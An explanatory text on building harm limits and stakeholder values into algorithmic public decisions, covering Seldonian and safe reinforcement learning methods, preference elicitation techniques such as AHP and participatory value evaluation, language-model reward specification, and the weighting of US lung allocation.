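Suppose the city tests a new evacuation rule on 400 held-out records. Residents lose an average of 0.5 fewer days of services than under the current rule, with a standard deviation of 8 days. With δ = 5%, the upper bound on the change in harm is about −0.5 + 1.65 × 8/√400 = +0.16 days, so the rule fails. With 1,600 records and the same average and standard deviation, the bound is −0.17 days and the rule passes. "No solution found" can therefore mean there is too little data, even if the rule is harmless. The guarantee no longer holds if a team keeps submitting new candidates to the same test until one passes.

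In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 students in Brazil from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for the two groups within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. In a related test, two existing fairness methods each produced unfair results under at least one of five definitions of fairness.

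The experiment closest to decision support concerned insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The standard algorithm's reward included a penalty for low blood sugar, yet the algorithm often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. Its limit on low blood sugar was the average under the existing treatment, so low blood sugar could get worse on some days if it improved on others. The limit also would not have protected someone whose existing treatment was dangerous from that danger.

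Some harms appear only years after a decision. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to these delayed harms with ELF, which estimates a new model's effect by reweighting records of what happened to people after an earlier model's predictions. If the old model made a certain prediction for similar people 20% of the time and the new one would make it 60% of the time, each record with that prediction counts three times.

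The researchers tested ELF on data about young people leaving foster care in the United States. ELF had to predict who would find a full-time job without making later outcomes for Black or White youth worse than under the old model. Over 500 trials, it never returned a model that broke either limit, while every rival method often or always broke at least one. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83% accurate, compared with more than 90% for the rivals. With 4,096 records, it returned a model 91% of the time. However, the delayed effect came from a formula the researchers wrote, so the experiment tests the statistics but provides little evidence about foster care.

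ELF's guarantee also assumes that the world stays the same between data collection and use. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular difficulty for delayed effects, because measuring a ten-year effect takes ten years.

### How often the limits hold in practice

Most safe-learning methods have no such final test. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. A method counted as safe on a task if its final policy kept the average harm below the limit. The table also shows the number of tasks on which each method had the highest reward of all safe methods.

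| Method | Safe, share of tasks | Best safe result, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (PPO) | 12% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty for harm (PPOCost) | 50% | 1 |
| Lagrangian (PPOLag) | 96% | 2 |
| Lagrangian with a more responsive price (PPOPID) | 79% | 1 |
| Penalty that grows after violations (P3O) | 71% | 8 |
| Limited policy changes (FOCOPS) | 83% | 6 |
| Alternates between reward and harm (CRPO) | 58% | 3 |
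| Safety budget in the state (PPOSauté) | 25% | 1 |

The adjustable penalty did far better than the fixed one, but it usually gave up more reward than the best competing methods. The budget method aims to meet the strictest type of limit but was among the least reliable here, so a strict definition of safety does not show that the software achieves it. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the Lagrangian method lost much more reward when the limit was tightened from 25 to 15 than it gained when the limit was loosened from 25 to 35.

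A policy that meets a harm limit at the end of training may have broken it earlier. On a task that limits a humanoid robot's speed, P3O complied at the end but exceeded the permitted harm by more than 100% on average over the training run. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), two earlier methods broke the limit at first and needed nearly 500 rounds to meet it. Such violations hurt nobody in a simulation, but a hospital that let a policy learn on its patients would have to count them. A policy can also meet the limit on average while breaking it in individual episodes, which is why *SteinGate* (2026) reports the share of episodes that meet the limit.

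Robot tasks are very different from public decisions. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses nine planning problems, including when to switch power plants on and how to stock a supply chain. Existing methods handled some of these, but others "expose fundamental limitations in current approaches".

The clearest evidence about changed conditions comes from diabetes. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) used eight safe-learning methods to train policies that recommend insulin and meals. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on others. For seven of the methods, blood sugar was in the target range 83% to 89% of the time with the training patient but 74% to 78% with new patients, below the researchers' goal of 80%. With new patients, all seven also missed the goal for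 a separate measure of clinical risk. The eighth method kept blood sugar in range less than 40% of the time with both training and new patients. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, but a policy used in a new hospital or a warmer climate faces a similar problem.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield, a program that forecasts blood sugar for each likely recommendation and discourages those that lead out of the safe range. In type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield raised the Lagrangian method's time in range by 14 percentage points. Without a pump, the gain was 4 points, and blood sugar fluctuated more. The shield's guarantee holds only if forecast errors stay within a limit. To avoid overreacting, the shield also suspends its forecasts when blood sugar is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, although low blood sugar starts below 70.

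*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the general weakness, which is assuming that limits remain valid after deployment. If the yearly chance of a storm rises from 10% to 15%, Harbour's average under the flood city's lottery rises from 1,500 person-days to 2,250. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the chance of a violation is at most α + Lδ, where α is the chance under the old conditions, δ is the size of the change and L is the system's sensitivity to it. A city planning for 2100 knows neither δ nor L, so it would have to keep checking the limit against new data.

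### Are rights for sale?

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which restrict what anyone may do to a person however much others would gain. On this view, if Harbour's residents have a right to basic services, savings elsewhere in the city can't justify taking them away. T. M. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about a technician who is trapped at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a World Cup match, but Scanlon thinks we must free him however many people are watching. If we chose by minimising a weighted sum of harms, we would leave him there if the audience were large enough.

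The cap of 1,500 person-days is a poor version of such a right because it limits the district's total and not what each resident can suffer. If four residents had no water all year, that would use up nearly the whole allowance, but the city would still comply. A limit for each person comes closer to what Nozick meant, although it needs far more data and leaves fewer policies to choose from.

Economists correctly object that a limit only hides the trade-off. A council that settles for 1,500 person-days, when 1,499 would have cost another $800, has declined to pay $800 to avoid one person-day. But limits and prices still lead to different decisions when circumstances change. Suppose that plan B costs $20m a year more than plan A instead of $2m. A policy with a fixed price of $1,000 per Harbour person-day would switch from plan B to plan A. Under the limit, the lottery would stay the same, but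 it would now cost $17m a year and imply a price of $8,000 per person-day.

A defender of rights would say that Harbour's claim shouldn't depend on the price of concrete. A critic would ask what else the extra $10.8m could have paid for. The limit is hard to defend if the money would have bought ambulances that save more people from worse harm, because those people have claims too. If it would only have lowered taxes, the critic's case is much weaker.

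Nozick himself raised a deeper problem for limits, which is how small the probability of violating a right must be before an action is permissible. If any probability is too much, nobody may drive a car, and none of the city's plans is acceptable. If the threshold is 1%, somebody has to justify choosing 1% rather than 2%. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith pointed out in 2006 that such a threshold also gives odd results when decisions are taken together. A hundred independent decisions, each with a 1% chance of serious harm, may all be permissible individually, yet the chance of at least one harm is 63%. One answer is to limit the risk of the whole programme, as the thirty-year limit does, but somebody then has to decide which decisions belong to the programme.

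Hansson has proposed a different test, under which exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, but most of them also benefit from the roads. Plan A would fail this test unless Harbour's residents got a share of what the city saves by leaving them unprotected. The test gives a reason for accepting some risks and not others, but a computer would still need a numerical limit to apply it.

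### Who sets the limit, and what happens if nothing meets it

Thomas and colleagues let the user of the algorithm choose g and δ. For an insulin program, the user could be a doctor or a manufacturer, while the patient bears the harm. Weber and colleagues add that someone with bad intentions could use their method to enforce bias.

Legislators can set the limit instead. Since 2017, Dutch law has set a target that by 2050 everyone who lives behind a dyke will have a yearly chance of dying in a flood of at most 1 in 100,000. The standard is stricter where a flood would kill many people or do great economic damage. The Dutch therefore set a minimum level of protection for each person and weigh costs against benefits when considering more, which avoids the worst faults of either method alone.

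A limit may also be impossible to meet. If Harbour's cap were 400 person-days, even plan B would exceed it by 100, and with η = 0.3 the price would rise by $30 every round indefinitely. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) warns that the multiplier may have no finite upper bound in such cases, and adds a term that holds it down. This steadies the training, but plan B would still exceed the cap, and a council that sees only the finished policy may not notice. It is more honest to report that no solution was found, although the current policy then usually stays in place, and it may break the limit too.

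Limits can also conflict with one another. Suppose Hill's residents get a cap of 400 person-days without services a year, alongside Harbour's 1,500. Hill's cap requires plan A at least 67% of the time, and Harbour's allows it at most 40%. If the computer minimises the total excess, it keeps the 40% lottery, and only Hill exceeds its cap, with 560 person-days without services. If Hill's limit comes first, Harbour has about 2,170. Either rule weighs one district against the other, which the limits were supposed to avoid.

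Before choosing between them, the council can ask the engineers for more options. If the city can afford it, Plan D, with its pumps in Harbour, would meet both limits, with 1,200 person-days a year in Harbour and none in Hill.

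## How people's values are turned into weights and rewards

The prices and limits in the flood city have so far come from the council or the engineers. Preference elicitation is a structured way of asking people questions and computing such numbers from their answers. Few residents could say what a person-day without services is worth in dollars, so analysts ask easier questions and infer the dollar figure.

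### Asking how much things matter

In swing weighting, an analyst describes an imaginary plan that is as bad as possible on everything. For plans A, B and E, it would cost $7m a year and leave people without services for 3,200 person-days. The analyst asks a person which item they would most like to improve to its best level ($5m or 1,300 person-days) and gives that improvement 100 points. The person then rates the other improvement against it. Suppose they choose the person-days and give the cost saving 60 points. Avoiding 1,900 person-days without services is then worth 100 points, and saving $2m is worth 60. This values avoiding one person-day at about $1,750, so the policy recommends plan B.

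This assumes that every person-day is worth the same and that its value doesn't depend on what the city spends. The answer also depends on the range of costs. If the worst plan cost $9m, the possible saving would double, so the same person should rate it twice as high. In experiments published in 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found that people adjust too little. Someone who gave 60 points again would end up with a price of about $3,500 per person-day, even though their values hadn't changed.

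Another approach is to find the point where someone is indifferent between two improvements. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) describes a survey that compares extra money for a household with other benefits. If a respondent is indifferent between $a and an amount b of some benefit, the weight of that benefit is a/b. The survey also measures how much respondents care who receives the money. Suppose a respondent values $100 for one household as much as $121 for an otherwise identical household with two fewer children. Each extra child then multiplies the weight on a household's money by √1.21, or 1.1. Some respondents found the survey's selector confusing, but several welcomed the idea of basing policy on residents' preferences.

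The analytic hierarchy process, or AHP, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, uses only comparisons between pairs of items. For each pair, a person says which item is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. Suppose a council member compares person-days, cost and the gap between the two districts:

| | Person-days | Cost | Gap | Product of the row | Cube root | Weight |
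|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-days | 1 | 3 | 5 | 15 | 2.47 | 0.65 |
| Cost | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Gap | 1/5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Each item's weight is its cube root divided by the sum of the three cube roots. (Saaty used the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three items.) The answers are slightly inconsistent, because if person-days are three times as important as cost, and cost is twice as important as the gap, person-days should be six times as important as the gap, not five.

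To measure the inconsistency, the analyst multiplies the matrix by the weights. With perfectly consistent answers, each weight would become exactly three times as large. Here the factor, λ, is 3.004. The consistency ratio is

CR = (λ − n) / (n − 1) / RI

where n is the number of items and RI is the average value of (λ − n)/(n − 1) for random answers, about 0.58 for three items. The result is 0.003, far below Saaty's limit of 0.1. If the council member had instead called the gap twice as important as person-days, the ratio would be 0.63, and the analyst would ask them to reconsider.

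A low consistency ratio shows only that the answers are consistent with one another. "Cost is twice as important as the gap" has no clear meaning unless people specify how much cost and how large a gap they are comparing, as swing weighting requires. AHP's original version can also reverse its ranking of two plans for no good reason when a third is added, because it scales the plans' scores on each item to add up to 1. Suppose two items have equal weight, and plans X and Y score in the ratio 3 to 1 on the first item and 3 to 7 on the second. X wins by 0.525 to 0.475, but if someone adds an exact copy of X, Y wins by 0.341 to 0.330. AHP is still in serious use, including in public exercises on how to rank patients for organ transplants in the United States.

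### Working back from choices

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose between packages of consequences instead of stating weights, and researchers use a statistical model to find the weights that best explain those choices. *Diabolical dilemmas of COVID-19* (Chorus, Sandorf and Mouter, 2020) used this method to study how Dutch people wanted to end the first lockdown. The researchers obtained 1,009 usable surveys from a panel on 22 April 2020. Each participant chose nine times between two exit strategies, described by deaths, lasting physical and mental injuries, children falling behind at school, households losing income, a one-off tax, and pressure on health workers.

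The model gives each strategy a value V, which is a weighted sum of its consequences, and assumes that people choose strategy 1 with probability

P(1) = exp(V₁) / ( exp(V₁) + exp(V₂) )

The estimated weights were −0.572 per 10,000 deaths and −0.196 per €1,000 of tax. If strategy 1 leads to 10,000 fewer deaths than the alternative but costs each household €2,000 more in tax, its value is higher by 0.572 − 0.392 = 0.18, and the model predicts that about 54% of people would choose it.

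The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which respondents would trade one outcome for another. To avoid one death, the average respondent would accept 10 lasting physical injuries, 15 lasting mental health problems, 18 children with a lasting disadvantage at school, or 77 households with a large, long-term loss of income. When summed over some eight million households, the tax weight implies a value of about €2.3m per death avoided. Chorus and colleagues note that this is close to the Dutch road authority's figure of €2.6m, which suggests that the answers were not arbitrary.

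A designer could copy these rates into a reward, but they are averages over people who disagree widely. The researchers used the model to sort people into three groups, and a reward built on the averages would match none of them. One group, a fifth of the sample, put no detectable weight on deaths and a very high weight on taxes. Older people were over-represented in it, although the virus was most dangerous to them. A second group, 29% of the sample, gave heavy weight to everything except the tax. The remaining half cared mainly about deaths and pressure on health workers.

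A weighted sum, which gives each death a fixed weight, also misses one pattern in the answers. When a strategy combined more deaths with lower taxes, groups making up three-quarters of the sample disliked it more than its separate effects could explain. Psychologists call this taboo trade-off aversion. These people did trade deaths against other losses, but they resisted accepting more deaths to save tax money. A reward could represent this with an extra penalty for that combination.

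### Questions that rule out weights

A fixed questionnaire wastes questions on comparisons whose answers are already clear. An adaptive one uses each answer to choose the next question. Let x be the price of a person-day in Harbour and y the price in Hill, and suppose that all we know is that both lie between $0 and $2,000. Compared with plan A, plan B costs $2m a year more on average, spares Harbour 2,500 person-days and costs Hill 600. If a council member prefers plan B, then

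2,500x − 600y ≥ 2,000,000, or x ≥ 800 + 0.24y

If y is $1,000, for example, x must be at least $1,040. This single answer rules out 52% of all combinations of x and y.

The most useful next question is one to which the remaining combinations give different answers. For each question, a computer can find the lowest and highest difference in value between the two options across these combinations. Before the first answer, the difference between plans B and A ranged from −$3.2m to +$3m, so the question was worth asking. After the answer, the difference can't be negative, so asking again would reveal nothing.

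A better second question is whether the city should spare Harbour 1,000 person-days or Hill 2,000. Sparing Harbour is the better choice under about 43% of the remaining combinations, and sparing Hill under the other 57%. If the council member chooses Harbour, only a fifth of the original combinations are left.

If each answer deletes the combinations of weights it rejects, one mistaken answer permanently removes the person's true weights. With a 5% chance of error per answer, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is 40%. A safer method lowers the probability of the rejected combinations without deleting them. If all combinations start equally likely and each answer has a 10% chance of error, the first answer would raise the total probability of the combinations it favours from 48% to 89%. This method needs more questions, but a later answer can correct an earlier one.

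### Food donations and 23 personal models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipient of each donation, often based on convenience, and a fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (*WeBuildAI*, 2019) asked the people involved to help design an algorithm for these decisions. The participants were three staff members, six volunteers (counting one couple as one), and people from eight recipient organisations and six donors.

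Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in travel time, poverty, income, access to food, size and recent donations. The computer fitted a personal model to each participant's answers. The model scores an organisation by a weighted sum of these features. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, compared the results with those of their fitted models and chose between the two. Ten preferred the fitted model and five preferred their own rules.

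The type of question influenced the answers. One staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote rules, but travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of daily work. She kept the model based on her comparisons and called the one based on her rules more idealistic. Another participant chose his own rules, although they predicted 76% of his later choices and the fitted model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow principles rather than case-by-case reactions. If he was right, a model that predicts people's choices more accurately may represent their values less well.

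For every donation, each personal model ranks all eligible organisations. A voting method called the Borda count then combines the rankings. With m organisations, first place earns m − 1 points, second place m − 2, and so on down to zero. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with 3 points, a has 2 and c has 1.

Participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. On average they gave staff 46%, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Because there were three staff members and eight recipient representatives, each staff member had about five times as much influence as each recipient representative.

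Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its selections with what the staff had done:

| | Staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 is equal, 100 is most unequal) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations received by the bottom half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
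| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm made donations more equal without longer journeys. Choosing eligible organisations at random lowered the Gini index further, to 32, so much of the gain in equality may come from no longer relying on the staff's memory. Participants' weights had a clearer effect on donations to poorer areas, which neither random choice nor the staff favoured. The study doesn't show whether a good designer working alone would have achieved the same. It is also a simulation on old records, and in the finished tool staff see the top 12 organisations and make the decision themselves.

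The process had value apart from the allocations. Staff learned that volunteers cared less about travel time than staff had assumed, and participants said taking part made them trust the algorithm more. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food. No one who eats the donated food took part. The charity had no contact details for them, so the researchers let employees of the recipient organisations represent them. All but one of the participants were White, and those who reported their education had all attended college.

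### Citizens with a government's budget

Personal models take hours of each participant's time. Participatory value evaluation (PVE) is an online method for much larger groups. Participants see several policy options, their expected effects and a limit, such as a budget. They recommend either a package of options that fits within the limit or doing nothing, and explain their choices in writing.

Flood protection was an early use of participatory value evaluation. In *An introduction to Participatory Value Evaluation*, Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2019) asked 2,900 citizens about projects along the Dutch river Waal. Participants preferred projects that combined stronger dikes with space for the river to flood safely, particularly if these also helped nature and recreation. In *Participatory value evaluation for the evaluation of flood protection schemes*, Mouter, Koster and Dekker (2021) present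 a version that gives participants a private budget as well as the government's, so they can also consider what projects cost them personally.

In the best-known PVE, reported in *Public participation in crisis policymaking*, Mouter, Hernandez and Itten (2021) asked Dutch citizens between 29 April and 4 May 2020 which of eight lockdown measures to relax. The scarce resource was hospital capacity, and participants could not choose a package that raised pressure on healthcare by more than 50%. To work out how much the measures' effects mattered to participants, the researchers had to show different people different estimates of those effects. A panel chosen to match the population by age and gender supplied 3,358 responses, and another 26,293 people took part through an open website.

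Most participants wanted some relaxation, but few accepted heavy overload in hospitals and other care. The panel's packages raised pressure on the health system by 28% on average, and the open group's by 32%. The most popular option in both groups was reopening close-contact businesses such as hairdressers. Participants disliked special freedoms for people with immunity or for the northern provinces, and many said that rules should unite the country. About 80% considered PVE a good way to involve citizens in these decisions.

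The study also reports that participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 among older people. The earlier choice experiment could not have found this, because officials had told its designers that a breakdown of deaths by age was irrelevant to their decisions. Academics suggested the distinction for the PVE. However, if the errors in the two estimates behind the figure of 168 are independent, its 95% range is roughly 90 to 250, so the data are compatible with weighting both age groups equally. Nearly nine in ten of the responses behind the estimate also came from the self-selected group.

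The evidence on reliability is mixed, because the PVE results only partly match those of the choice experiment a week earlier. In the choice experiment, one death weighed as much as 77 households with a large loss of income. The PVE estimates imply about 67 households for an older person's death and 112 for a younger person's, which is reasonably close. But lasting mental injuries clearly mattered in the choice experiment and had no detectable effect in the PVE.

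The PVE model also has a constant for each option, which captures everything people liked or disliked about it apart from the listed effects, and these constants are very large. If the listed effects were equal, people would prefer reopening close-contact businesses to reopening bars and entertainment so strongly that it would take 9,600 extra deaths among over-70s to cancel the preference. The estimates participants saw for reopening close-contact businesses ranged from only 200 to 1,000 such deaths, so they were choosing mostly by what the measure was. They may have cared about things missing from the list or paid little attention to the numbers. Either way, a reward that contains only the listed effects would leave out most of what determined their advice.

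The written reasons can help fill that gap. In another Dutch PVE, 1,376 people distributed 100 points among six energy policies for the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (2024) uses the points and the reasons to estimate how each person ranks five values. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) then groups the same participants around several sets of values instead of imposing one compromise on everyone. If residents of different areas mostly belonged to different groups, the municipality could propose different policies for those areas.

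Participatory value evaluation (PVE) can also address how to share burdens. *How to build a campfire?* (2026) used a PVE in Utrecht to ask whether all neighbourhoods should share the cost of replacing gas heating or each should pay its own. The organisers put flyers through doors in areas with few responses.

### Preferences about the objective itself

Most of these methods ask for weights on a list that somebody else has written. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, go a step further and let people influence the objective. In their main example, a designer wants to divide goods so that the sum of people's benefits is as large as possible, but some people also dislike inequality. Person i therefore values an allocation at

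vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢIᵢ⁺ − βᵢIᵢ⁻

Here uᵢ is the person's own benefit, Iᵢ⁺ is how far others are ahead of them on average, and Iᵢ⁻ is how far they are ahead of others. The designer asks each person for α and β, then maximises the sum of the vᵢ instead of the uᵢ.

Suppose one allocation gives two people benefits of 10 and 2, and another gives them 6 and 5. The first has the larger ordinary sum, 12 to 11. Now suppose each person's value falls by α = 0.3 for every unit they have less than the other, and by β = 0.2 for every unit they have more. The first allocation is then worth 8.4 − 0.4 = 8.0 and the second 5.8 + 4.7 = 10.5, so the designer selects the second. This choice lowers the ordinary sum by 1 but raises the total based on what people say they want by 2.5.

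Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss, as a share of the total benefit, grows at most in proportion to how strongly people dislike inequality, however many people there are. The gain can be many times larger than the loss, but one person may lose much of their benefit. In the example, the first person's benefit falls from 10 to 6. With many people, the worst ratio of a person's old benefit to their new one can grow in proportion to the number of people.

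These results are theorems about a model. The gain can never be negative, because the new allocation is by definition the best one under the new objective. The important question is whether α and β describe real people. The designer also still chooses which concerns people can express and adds up the results with equal weight, so a person who reports a stronger dislike of inequality has more influence. This gives people a reason to exaggerate, and the paper discusses ways to elicit honest answers.

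In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) learn a separate reward for each type of stakeholder. Each reward scores every combination of situation, action and outcome from 0 to 1. A second model predicts the outcomes, and the system averages each stakeholder's scores over them. The system then tries several compromise rules and keeps the one that does best on measures the user has selected and weighted.

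The flood city's nursing homes show what this adds. If the city moves residents, 60% are well a month later, compared with 50% if they stay. Suppose a resident gives 1 to staying and being well, 0.8 to moving and being well, and 0 to being unwell. The city's office gives 1 to being well and 0 to being unwell after staying, but 0.3 to being unwell after a move, because nobody can then accuse it of inaction. The expected scores are:

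| | Resident | Office | Sum | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.48 | 0.72 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| Stay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

If the council used only a prediction, it would favour moving the resident. With separate rewards, it can see that the resident would rather stay and that the result depends on the compromise rule. It can also see that the office's interest in avoiding blame is counted, and decide whether to count it.

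Vineis and colleagues report that their framework outperformed purely predictive systems on several measures in two case studies. This is partly to be expected, because the framework selects its rule using the user's own measures. It also assumes that people answer honestly and that one person's scores can be compared with another's. The framework also accepts synthetic scores, in which case a good result shows that it can satisfy the preferences its designers assumed stakeholders would have.

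### Language models as intermediaries

Turning a goal such as "give priority to older mothers" into a reward used to require a programmer. In 2024, Nikhil Behari and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it for ARMMAN, the Indian organisation with too few staff to call every mother in its health programme. A user typed a goal, and the language model wrote the reward as code. The system trained a policy on that reward in a simulation, then gave the language model a summary of which mothers would receive calls, and the model revised the code. This let health workers change priorities without programming, but the researchers tested it only in simulation and did not measure any mother's health.

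Requests can also conflict, for instance when a user wants to favour both the oldest and the poorest mothers. Later the same year, Shresth Verma and colleagues addressed this with a system in which the language model only proposes rewards, and a separate program chooses among them using a welfare function that the user selects. The user therefore sets the trade-off explicitly, and it no longer depends on how the language model interprets the request.

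Both systems needed a simulation to check each reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, removed that step. Their method, EARS, has two stages:

1. **Features.** One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss which objectives people might have and which of them the available data can measure. The result is a short list of features, such as the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of a lockdown, each with a plausible range.
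2. **Weights.** The computer invents pairs of outcomes by drawing values from these ranges, and a person or a language model says which outcome is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. In one version, the computer keeps only weights consistent with every answer and selects the pair on which these weights disagree most, as in the Harbour and Hill example.

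The researchers tested EARS on simulated lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. They used two "true" rewards for each task and measured how similarly the true and learned rewards ranked 500 simulated runs. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In the version that needs no human answers, a language model judged the pairs based on a realistic description of the objective.

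EARS scored 0.85 on an insulin objective that put health risks first, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. On an objective that put treatment costs and deaths first, EARS scored 0.89 and direct writing scored 0.79. EARS did worse than direct writing on one traffic objective. It scored only 0.32 on one lockdown objective, even with a far more detailed description than a real stakeholder could be expected to write. Each result is an average of three runs.

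In these tests, EARS had to recover values set by a formula, not those of a real person. One language model turned the formula into a written description, and another used that description to evaluate outcomes. The results are therefore good evidence that EARS can turn a clear written statement of values into a reward, but no evidence that the statement, or the features the two language models agreed on, would match what patients or residents care about. A simulated Harbour resident might well produce a useful reminder of a dialysis patient whom the engineers forgot. But the simulation can't show how many residents share a view, and nobody in Harbour has authorised it to accept a loss on their behalf.

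Language models can imitate particular people more closely when given interviews with them. In a 2024 study, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model's answers to a standard social survey matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This is a close match, but it required real interviews, and the survey questions were more familiar than a choice between money and days without water.

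EARS can also use human answers in its second stage, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave this to future work. They ask whether people can judge invented outcomes that may be physically impossible, such as a strict lockdown in which infections still rise sharply. The number of questions is another obstacle. In the main tests where the true formula supplied the answers, EARS used 1,000 comparisons when the answers had no errors and 2,000 when they did. At 20 seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take one resident more than five hours.

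## A full case: values and weights in US organ allocation

Few people would complete 1,000 comparisons. In 2020, participants in an exercise on how the United States should allocate donor lungs spent an average of eight minutes on it. Their answers helped shape a national rule that took effect in 2023. A 2026 study of donor hearts asked each participant about 40 questions and used the answers to train a policy.

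Only the heart study produced a learned policy, which has run only in simulation. The lung rule is a scoring formula whose weights a committee chose after consulting people.

### Asking 196 people about lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, used to sort lung candidates into 36 groups for each donor. One group contained every candidate aged 12 or over with the donor's blood type and within 250 nautical miles. Everyone in that group came before anyone in the next, so a patient at 249 miles could get the lungs ahead of a much sicker patient at 251 miles whose blood type was compatible but not identical. Within each group, a lung allocation score ranked the candidates. The score gave two-thirds of its weight to urgency and one-third to expected survival in the first year after a transplant.

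The OPTN wanted to replace the groups with one score for each candidate, an approach it calls continuous distribution. To choose the weights, it first asked a research firm to estimate the weights its existing policy implied. It then invited anyone interested to compare six attributes in pairs, using the analytic hierarchy process (AHP). Alcorn (2020) reports the results in *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise*. Of the 196 participants, 44% worked at transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient category, mostly transplant recipients and their relatives.

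The groups disagreed about several attributes. Hospital staff were the only group to rank medical urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover and place organs ranked a patient's past organ donation first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. When comparing survival after a transplant with urgency, the general public gave survival 64% of the weight, almost the reverse of the existing score. Most groups agreed on giving priority to children.

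The community column below counts each of six groups equally, so the roughly 86 hospital staff together count for one-sixth. The last column shows the weights the OPTN eventually adopted.

| Attribute | Existing policy | Committee | Community | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (survival without a transplant) | 7% | 27% | 18% | 25% |
| Survival after a transplant | 3% | 10% | 19% | 25% |
| Age under 18 | 4% | 26% | 22% | 20% |
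| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 5% | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Prior living donor | none | 9% | 11% | 5% |
| Distance and efficient placement | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10% |

(The committee's column adds up to only 91%. A weight of 19% for biology would complete it and would also fit the trade-offs that the committee later saw, so the 10% is probably a misprint.)

Alcorn explains that the 81% weight for distance is partly absurd because it comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, which is farther than lungs normally travel. As in swing weighting, the weight depends on the range of distances compared. With realistic distances it was much lower, though still the largest.

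The participants in the lung exercise saw no such ranges. In October 2020, OPTN staff showed the lung committee what the answers implied (OPTN, 2020). Under the existing policy, one day less of expected survival on the waiting list counted as much as being 1.2 nautical miles closer to the donor. The equivalent distance was 27 nautical miles under the community's weights and 47 under the committee's own. One member found these rates unsettling and said they would have answered differently if the comparisons had come with numbers. Staff had considered a discrete-choice experiment, which would have supplied numbers, but thought it worked less well with patients. Another member reported that some patients had found even the simpler exercise stressful because they felt they were playing God.

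The wording also affected the answers. "Survival after a transplant" meant survival for one year, which the committee's chair called almost a given. Members said they would have answered differently if asked about long-term survival.

### Ten options and one formula

The committee treated the weights from the exercise as a starting point. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes ten sets of weights that the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients then simulated. Of the first four sets, two were close to the community's answers, one put 40% on efficiency, and one put 40% on biology. Miller and Alcorn justify the 40% on biology by saying that biology had received about that much in the exercise, although Alcorn's own report gives 18%.

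While the first simulations were still under way, the committee decided to count five years of survival after a transplant instead of one. Researchers at MIT also used machine learning to show how much each goal could gain from a change in the weights. They found, for example, that raising the weight on children above 30% brought children no further benefit. The second round varied the weight on efficiency and the balance between urgency and survival after a transplant:

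| Urgency to later survival | Efficiency | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance, nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | | 435 | 23.4% | 195 |
| 1:1 (adopted) | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 |
| 1:1 | 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 |
| 1:1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 |
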